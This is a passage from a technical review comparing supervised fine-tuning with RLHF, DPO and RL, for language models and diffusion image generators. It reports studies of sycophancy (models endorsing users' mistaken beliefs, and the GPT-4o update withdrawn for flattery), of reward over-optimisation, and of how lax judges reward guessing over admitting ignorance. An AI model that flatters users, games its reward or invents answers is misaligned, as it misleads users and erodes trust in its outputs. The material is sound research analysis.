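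They chose their early checkpoint for its high accuracy under the new rule, so some luck inflates its score. Still, the loss on new-rule examples supports their account. It fell for about 100 steps, then rose above its level before training. The paper is an unfinished draft about a single game and describes further experiments as still under way.

To see what changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues also decomposed each weight matrix into a set of directions and the strength with which the matrix acts along each one. Neither SFT nor RL changed the strengths much, but both rotated the directions. Restoring the original directions in the first quarter of the layers, or restoring the strongest 20% of directions, recovered 70–80% of performance under the new rule. If this holds for other tasks, developers could undo some of the damage with little compute and without RL.

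The simplest remedy would be to stop SFT earlier, but a developer who tested only familiar problems would not know when to stop, because accuracy under the new rule began to fall while accuracy under the training rule was still rising. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, instead proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

### Variety

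To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from the SFT and RLHF models. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post shared far more of their wording than the SFT model's did, and were closer in meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no clear difference between the models.

They also compared summaries of different posts. A model that writes one standard summary for each post might still vary a great deal from post to post, or it might reuse the same phrases everywhere. RLHF reduced this variety too, but only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model and did not reduce it on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences can't be the whole cause and the RL training must have contributed.

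The effect of the KL penalty was a surprise. When Kirk and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 1, variety within each post went down instead of up, and the summaries generally got worse. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective approaches the SFT model as the penalty grows, so it cannot explain this result. Something about how PPO reached its solution probably does. (The section on divergences describes other experiments in which a stronger penalty did preserve variety.)

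These findings apply to short summaries. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones. SFT also affects variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

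Kirk and colleagues suggest SFT for uses that need varied outputs, such as writing stories or generating many candidates for a reward model to choose from. They consider variety less important for a chatbot than RLHF's better results on the hardest prompts, because users will ask things nobody anticipated.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A network that learns a new task often loses abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or RL to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Because the amount of forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated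 benchmarks hardly changed with RL, but with SFT they fell as the new skill improved, most steeply in the models trained on maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was

KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task

where π₀ is the model before training. One can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. They tested it on a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%, and the change in the network's internal activations at most 55%. In the language models, the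 divergence explained 71%.

Two equally accurate models can be at very different distances from the initial network. Suppose, for example, that when shown a 4, the network initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 30% of the time.

| Network | "4" | "8" | Odd digit | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| After reweighting its own correct answers | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.8 |
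| After imitating someone who always answers "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved about four times as far from the original network. RL trains on answers the network already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original, as in the first case. Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency "RL's Razor". SFT moves the network towards the demonstrations, whether or not they are close to what it already does.

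They also prove that, when the reward is 0 or 1, an idealised form of RL converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. The proof measures distance as KL(π‖π₀), whereas their predictor uses the opposite direction, but KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment (93%). More importantly, ordinary gradient steps favour whichever correct answer is already more common, as the section on divergences showed, so real training can end further from the starting policy than the theorem implies.

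### Is the loss to blame, or the data?

Several experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the training data. They calculated which labels for the digit task would give perfect accuracy with the smallest shift from the original network, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with RL. They also applied SFT to the outputs of an RL-trained model and found the same balance between learning and forgetting as with RL.

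They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Source of the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Little |
| Reinforcing only correct samples | The model itself | No | Little |
| SFT | External | No | More |
| SimPO | External | Yes | More |

Lai and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. In this experiment, forgetting depended heavily on the source of the responses and little on whether the model learned from wrong answers. The second method in the table is SFT on the model's own correct answers, repeated with fresh samples. A developer who can check answers may therefore avoid much of the forgetting while still using the SFT loss.

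Another approach combines human demonstrations with the model's own samples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes later work by Shenfeld and colleagues on self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as a teacher. The teacher has the demonstration in its prompt and guides the responses that the student model generates. This method needs no reward function and reduces forgetting while the student learns a new skill.

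### Tests in 2026

In later work, the evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT is stronger than the evidence that KL divergence explains the difference. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a large pretrained model forgot little when trained by RL on a sequence of tasks, and much more when trained by SFT instead.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the predictor on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured forgetting on instruction following and maths. After training on one dataset, models with a larger divergence had forgotten more, though the correlation was only moderate. After training on another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six models, so even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The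 results therefore give reason to doubt that the relationship is universal, but they can't refute it.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines circuits in Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which are groups of components that together carry out a particular function. Training on science questions with RL left more of the original circuits intact than training with SFT did. The paper argues that this may help explain forgetting where the divergence between outputs does not fully predict it. The model also learned the new task more slowly with RL, so some of RL's advantage may come from the model having learned less.

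*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* discusses a theoretical comparison of forward and reverse KL by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. In their setting, the forward-KL objective fits only data from the new task, while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that also contains the old behaviour. Including the old behaviour in the target encourages the model to retain it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL direction.

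### From checkable rewards to preferences

Chu, Jin, Shenfeld and their colleagues all used rewards that a program could check. In the main experiments above, only Kirk and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences, and they found a smaller and less consistent advantage in generalisation.

One reason to expect a difference is that a checkable reward cannot increase once every answer is correct. A reward model nearly always scores some answers above others, so the policy can keep changing long after its answers are good enough, and only the KL penalty or the end of training limits that change.

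In the ideal case, RLHF achieves its average reward with the smallest possible KL(π‖π_ref), because a policy with the same reward and a smaller divergence would score higher on the RLHF objective. But a high reward may still require a large divergence. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the RL stage reduced these declines more effectively than a stronger KL penalty.

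For offline DPO, the closest evidence is the SimPO experiment, in which training with a preference loss caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues took the chosen responses from the SFT data and the rejected ones from another model. Unlike SimPO, DPO uses a reference policy to limit how far the model moves, though only on the responses in its dataset. DPO on another model's responses may well cause forgetting like SFT, while DPO on pairs from the current policy should behave more like RL. These predictions still need a direct test. However, safety and maths scores dropped after DPO in Tülu 3, which shows that preference training can damage earlier abilities.

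The generalisation results are even harder to apply to DPO, because the model in Chu and colleagues' experiments could revise its answers in response to feedback, which offline DPO does not allow.

### Learning to invent answers

SFT may also teach a model to make things up, as John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. Suppose a demonstration correctly gives an obscure footballer's birthplace, but the model never learned this fact in pretraining. The example can teach the model to name a plausible town whenever someone asks for a birthplace, but not to retrieve the answer from what it knows. If the demonstration instead says "I don't know" about something the model does know, it teaches the model to withhold knowledge.

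The person who writes a demonstration cannot see what the model knows, and different models know different things. Even accurate demonstrations can therefore teach a model to make up facts. Yoav Goldberg made a similar argument in 2023, which Kirk and colleagues mention as a possible reason why RLHF generalises better.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers from its own knowledge and then receives a score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs 3. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

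p − 3(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 75%, so training favours answering when the model is likely to be right and admitting ignorance otherwise. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which questions the model is likely to get right.

However, this relies on a judge who notices mistakes. If the judge catches a share q of them and rewards the rest as if they were correct, the expected reward becomes

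p + (1 − p)(1 − 4q)

When the judge catches half the mistakes, a model does better by answering than by admitting ignorance if p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 50%. When the judge catches only a quarter, answering is better for any p above zero, so the best policy is to guess every time. The method can teach a model to admit ignorance, but whether it does depends on how often the judge's labels catch mistakes.

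Offline DPO is less likely to have this advantage. If the chosen response comes from a stronger model and contains facts that the trained model hasn't learned, DPO also rewards the trained model for stating them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the claim about SFT in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They questioned a PaLM 2 model repeatedly to estimate which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on short factual questions with varying shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Most of the damage was avoided by stopping training early, removing the unknown facts from the data, or changing their answers to "I don't know".

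This is good evidence that training on new facts during SFT can make a model less accurate. It supports Schulman's explanation less directly, because a model that loses facts it once got right may be forgetting them rather than learning to guess. The study also did not compare SFT with RL, so it does not test the second half of his argument. Changing the data largely removed the problem, so the cause is a mismatch between the demonstrations and the model, not the SFT loss alone.

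### Agreeing with the user

Preference training also poses a problem for truthfulness, because people do not always prefer true answers. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. The paper also found that, in a public set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people had chosen.

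Training can turn a slight bias of this kind into a large one. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to mistaken users endorse the mistake, and judges prefer such a response 62% of the time over one that corrects the mistake, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5.

| Training | Responses that endorse the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Winners-only fine-tuning | 35% |
| Ideal RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 41% |
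| Ideal RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% |

The bias towards sycophancy comes from the judges, and the training method determines how much it grows. Replacing RLHF with DPO would not reduce it in the ideal case, because both have the same optimum. SFT would reproduce sycophancy at the rate it occurs in the demonstrations.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its RL stage. During RL, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not.

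Sycophancy persists in newer models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in the paper's experiments rated sycophantic replies as better, so training on ratings like theirs would make a model more sycophantic. The study tested finished products, so its results can't be used to attribute the behaviour to one stage of training.

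Clearer evidence about the reward comes from OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version.

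### Optimising an imperfect reward

A reward model can be wrong in ways that no judge would endorse. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it will overrate some responses by accident, and a policy trained to maximise its score will learn to produce them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's score changed.

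At first both scores rose. Later the true score fell, although the smaller model's score kept improving. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_init)

Here π_init is the policy before RL, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for instance, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline. The KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, so in their setup it worked much like early stopping.

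Over-optimisation and sycophancy have different causes. If judges like flattery, a reward model that perfectly predicts their preferences will reward flattery, and collecting more of the same labels will not help. Over-optimisation can occur even when every label is right, because the reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike those it was trained on. Better coverage and more labels reduce over-optimisation.

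DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed that models trained with DPO and related losses also get worse as they move further from the reference policy, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the data. Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy much like the SFT term discussed earlier, but computed on samples from the base model.

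## Do the findings hold for image generators?

Language models generate one token at a time and give every response an exact probability. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, do neither, so they are a useful check on the explanations in the earlier sections. An explanation that also fits images probably doesn't depend on the details of text.

### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes some of it at each step, often over about 50 steps, until an image remains. To train it, developers take an image y with caption x, choose a noise level t and mix the image with random noise ε:

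y_t = a_t y + s_t ε

The coefficients a_t and s_t set the proportions of image and noise. The network receives the mixture, the caption and the noise level, and predicts ε. Its denoising error is

e_θ(y) = ‖ ε − ε_θ(y_t, x, t) ‖²

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why the exact probability of an image can't be computed in practice. Many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture, and one would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The denoising error, averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, instead gives an upper bound on −log π(y|x), up to a constant. SFT lowers this error on a set of good images, much as SFT for text lowers the negative log-probability of good responses.

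### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, assigns the reward to the whole sequence of denoising steps instead of the finished image. The log-ratio between policy and reference policy then splits into one term per step, and training needs to sample only one step at a time. With y_w as the chosen image and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

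L = −E [ log σ(u) ], where u = −B · [ ( e_θ(y_w) − e_ref(y_w) ) − ( e_θ(y_l) − e_ref(y_l) ) ]

Here B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The first bracket measures how much worse the policy is than the reference policy at denoising the chosen image, and the second does the same for the rejected image. The loss falls when the policy improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one.

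B is typically in the thousands, so tiny changes in the error matter. With B = 2,000, suppose the error falls by 0.0005 on the chosen image and rises by 0.0005 on the rejected one. The margin u is then 2, so the policy's implicit reward gives the chosen image an 88% probability of being preferred. The margin would be the same if the error rose by 0.001 on the chosen image and by 0.002 on the rejected one. Diffusion-DPO can therefore make chosen examples less likely, as DPO does for text.

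The loss only approximates DPO. It replaces the full sequence with single steps, and it gets its intermediate images by adding noise to images from the dataset. The exact version would need the intermediate images from which the policy itself would have produced those dataset images.

### SFT and Diffusion-DPO on the same dataset

The standard training set is Pick-a-Pic v2, in which people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. It has about 851,000 pairs, excluding ties. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on this dataset, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger, newer SDXL as base models. PickScore and ImageReward are models that predict which images people will prefer. The table gives their average scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

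| Training | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | −0.15 | 22.03 | 0.51 |
| SFT | 21.24 | 0.50 | 22.24 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.76 |
| DMPO (Li and colleagues' method) | 21.65 | 0.54 | 22.64 | 0.86 |

SFT beat Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scores and all three sets of prompts with SD1.5, but Diffusion-DPO won every one of those comparisons with SDXL.

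The likely reason is that the images came from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of SD1.5. Most of the chosen images were probably better than SD1.5's own, so imitating them helped. SDXL had less to learn by copying them, and SFT lowered its aesthetic score on all three sets of prompts. It could still learn from the difference between a chosen and a rejected image. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in text when they trained on weak pairs.

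The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Li and colleagues trained the SFT model for SD1.5 themselves but used the released Diffusion-DPO checkpoints. Different training settings could explain part of the gap on one base model, but would less easily explain why the order reversed on the other.

### Reversing the divergence

Li and colleagues blame the weaknesses of Diffusion-DPO on the forward KL. They prove that, for preference data sampled from the reference policy, its gradient is that of a forward KL from the ideal policy to a rescaled version of the trained one. DMPO (divergence minimisation preference optimisation) uses the reverse KL instead. For a single pair, its loss is

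L_DMPO = σ(u) log( σ(u) / (1 − α) ) + σ(−u) log( σ(−u) / α )

This is a reverse KL divergence between two distributions over which image wins the comparison. The policy gives the chosen image a probability σ(u) of winning, and the target gives it 1 − α, with α = 0.01 for SD1.5 and SDXL.

A pair has only two outcomes, so the formula doesn't directly show that DMPO concentrates on the best kinds of image. The differences between the losses are easier to see in the gradient. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up.

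| Current margin u | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

At the start of training, DMPO's gradient is more than twice as large as Diffusion-DPO's. DMPO gives almost no weight to pairs that the policy ranks firmly the wrong way round, some of which may be mislabelled. It also stops widening the margin at about 4.6 and reduces any larger margin, whereas Diffusion-DPO keeps widening it. Any of these properties might raise scores. Giving Diffusion-DPO the same 99% target would help to separate the effect of the stopping point from that of the direction of the divergence.

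DMPO achieved the best PickScore in every test, and human judges preferred its Stable Diffusion 1.5 images to those of the other methods. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, its lead over DPO was small. DPO raised PickScore from 22.23 to 22.81, and DMPO raised it to 22.94.

The direct evidence for mode-seeking comes from a toy experiment with points on a plane, where the preferred points formed two clusters in a ratio of 6:4. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster, as expected from the reverse KL. A model that behaved this way with images would neglect 40% of what people preferred.

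In another toy experiment, reported in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) labelled four of eight clusters as good and trained a small model with Diffusion-DPO. After long training, the model overfitted and lost some of the good clusters. Diffusion-DPO can therefore make a model's outputs too spread out or too concentrated, depending on the data and the length of training, so its forward KL cannot fully explain these results.

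### Using only good images

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, keep the good images and replace the rejected ones with the model's own output. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In simplified form, its loss is

L = e_φ(y_demo) − ‖ ε_θ(y_t, x, t) − ε_φ(y_t, x, t) ‖²

Here φ is the model in training, θ is a recent copy of it, and y_t is a partly denoised image that the copy generated. The first term is the SFT loss on a demonstration. The second term rewards the model when its predictions on the copy's images differ from the copy's predictions.

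Just after developers update the copy, the copy and the model are identical and the second term has no gradient, so the next step is plain SFT. The same happens at the start of each round of SPIN for text. As the model moves away from the copy, the second term pushes it further in the same direction. A threshold switches off the loss once the model separates a demonstration well enough from its own samples.

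Wu and colleagues trained SD1.5 on only 500 images from Pick-a-Pic. For each automatic score, the table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which Diffusion-DRO did better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Diffusion-DRO against | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 without further training | 87.8 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 88.6 |
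| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| SFT on the same 500 images | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| The same SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Diffusion-DRO made better use of the demonstrations than SFT, which matches the findings on inverse reinforcement learning for text. But SFT on the 500 images already produced most of the improvement in aesthetic score and ImageReward, so much of the benefit came from having a small set of very good images, whichever loss was used. In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to those from SFT followed by Diffusion-DPO 57% of the time.

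The method's loss needs no preference pairs, but the method still depends on preference data. Wu and colleagues ranked the training images with HPSv2, a model trained on human preferences, and kept the 500 highest-scoring ones.

### Pairs made from photographs

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the chosen images in Pick-a-Pic often have visible flaws, such as implausible details and unnatural colours. When both images in a pair are flawed, the label shows which is better but not what a good image would look like.

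They therefore built pairs from professional photographs, first removing those with dull colours. One model found the most noticeable region of each photograph, and another, based on SD1.5, repainted that region from the caption. They used the original as the chosen image and the repainted version as the rejected one. They discarded pairs with no visible damage, then kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

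Training first used the Diffusion-DRO loss to bring the model closer to the photographs, then applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. The table gives results for SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences, and DeQA measures technical image quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
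| Photographs, first stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| 512 photograph pairs, second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Popular AI-generated images, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The 512 pairs matched or beat the much larger labelled dataset, but only when combined with the first stage. On their own, they produced less than a quarter of the gain in PickScore. They did account for most of the gain in technical quality, which makes sense because the two images in each pair differ mainly in how well the repainted region turned out.

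The choice of rejected images made little difference. Repainting with stronger models gave similar scores, as did replacing the repainted photograph with a new SD1.5 image made from the caption. Increasing the number of pairs from 256 to 512 helped, but adding more brought diminishing returns. These results support Pan and colleagues' conclusion for text that the quality of the chosen examples matters more than the number of comparisons.

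Real photographs may not be the best choice. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website for sharing them, the model scored higher on all six of their measures. Either those images were better examples for these prompts, or the automatic scores favour the look of generated images.

More human judgement also went into the data than the figure of 512 suggests. Photographers and curators had already selected the photographs, and PickScore, the model used to choose the final set, was trained on the human comparisons in Pick-a-Pic.

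### Preference tuning as guidance

Diffusion models have long used a technique called classifier-free guidance to follow prompts more closely. At every denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to preferences:

ε_guided = ε_ref + w ( ε_tuned − ε_ref )

The base model supplies the prediction without preferences, and a model tuned with Diffusion-DPO supplies the one with them. A weight w of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and larger values go beyond it. In terms of probabilities, this approximately samples from

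π_ref(y|x) · ( π_tuned(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^w

The base model is thus the prior, as in the Bayesian account of RLHF. If the tuned model were the exact RLHF optimum, guidance with weight w would produce the optimum for β/w. In the earlier student email example, a weight of 2 would make a polite answer 93% likely instead of 65%, just as halving β did. Developers can therefore choose the strength of the preference after training and stop training early to limit overfitting.

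A second version uses no DPO at all. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the base model on the chosen images and another on the rejected ones, both with the ordinary SFT loss, and use

ε_guided = ε_ref + w ( ε_chosen − ε_rejected )

The email example shows why this can work. Of the winners, 32% were polite, compared with only about 8% of the losers. Multiplying the original odds by the ratio of these two distributions makes a polite answer 58% likely with w = 1 and 89% likely with w = 2. Each model only imitates its own data, but the difference between the two models reflects the preference. The SFT loss can therefore be used to learn from rejected examples, provided that a later step subtracts what the model learned from them.

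The next table shows how often each method beat the base model, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts.

| Method | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Guidance with a DPO-tuned model | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Guidance with separate chosen and rejected models | 68.8% | 70.8% |

The version with two SFT models did better than Diffusion-DPO on both base models. Guidance with a DPO-tuned model helped only on SDXL. Jiang and colleagues also report a better trade-off between reward and variety, but scores fell once the weight rose above about 6. Guidance with a tuned model doubles the computation needed to generate an image. However, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to imitate the guided output of the two-model version.

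### How far to trust the automatic scores

Most of these results depend on models that predict human preferences, and the same kinds of model often help to select the training data. Wu and colleagues left HPSv2 out of their evaluation because they had used it to choose their demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used PickScore to select photographs and also reported PickScore results. Their largest gains over Diffusion-DPO were on HPSv3, which was trained on the dataset the photographs came from.

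Different scores can also give conflicting results. SPO, a preference method that collects new samples during training, beat the original SDXL on 89% of Pick-a-Pic prompts according to PickScore, but on only 33% according to the CLIP score. The CLIP score has its own bias because SD1.5 uses the same text encoder. Wu and colleagues suggest that the score fell after SFT because fine-tuning moved the model away from that encoder's original behaviour.

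Scores can also rise while image quality falls. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 22.42 to 22.70 while technical quality fell from 4.09 to 3.96. According to Chen and colleagues, training against a learned reward can make images more uniform in style, and pairwise training often makes them smoother without making them more realistic.

The automatic scores are of some use. In Wu and colleagues' user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO to two competitors 57% and 67% of the time, close to the average automatic win rates of 60% and 64%. But a difference of a few hundredths of a point in PickScore, or a few percentage points in win rate, is weak evidence that one method is better unless people also see the difference.

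### Which explanations carry over?

The finding that the quality of chosen examples matters carries over best to image generators, since it explains both the reversal between SD1.5 and SDXL and the success of small curated sets. The idea that rejected examples provide a direction also fits, particularly with the guidance results from two SFT models. The argument based on the direction of the KL divergence is about as uncertain for images as for text.

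The evidence on fresh samples is mixed. On SDXL, SPO had an average win rate of 76.9% over the base model, against 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO, but on SD1.5 SPO averaged 61.0% and Diffusion-DPO 63.8%. When Wu and colleagues applied SPO after SFT, it did worse than SFT alone on three of four scores. They suggest that SFT had made the model's samples too similar for comparisons between them to be informative, which resembles the problem of coverage in language models. None of these results tests the idea that judging is simpler to learn than generating.

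Diffusion models also control robots, by removing noise from a sequence of movements instead of an image. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) trained robots to fold clothes in a user's preferred way. It compared ordinary diffusion training on 60 preferred demonstrations with several preference methods that also used 60 rejected demonstrations and a reference policy trained on a further 100. Averaged over nine tasks, ordinary training scored 0.56 out of 1 and DPO 0.55. The paper's own method, RKO, needs no pairs and gives more weight to preferred and rejected examples that look alike. It scored 0.69 and beat ordinary training in every task. Each task had only ten runs per method and the scores varied widely, so comparisons on individual tasks are unreliable. Still, the averages suggest that the benefit of rejected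 demonstrations depends on how the loss uses them.
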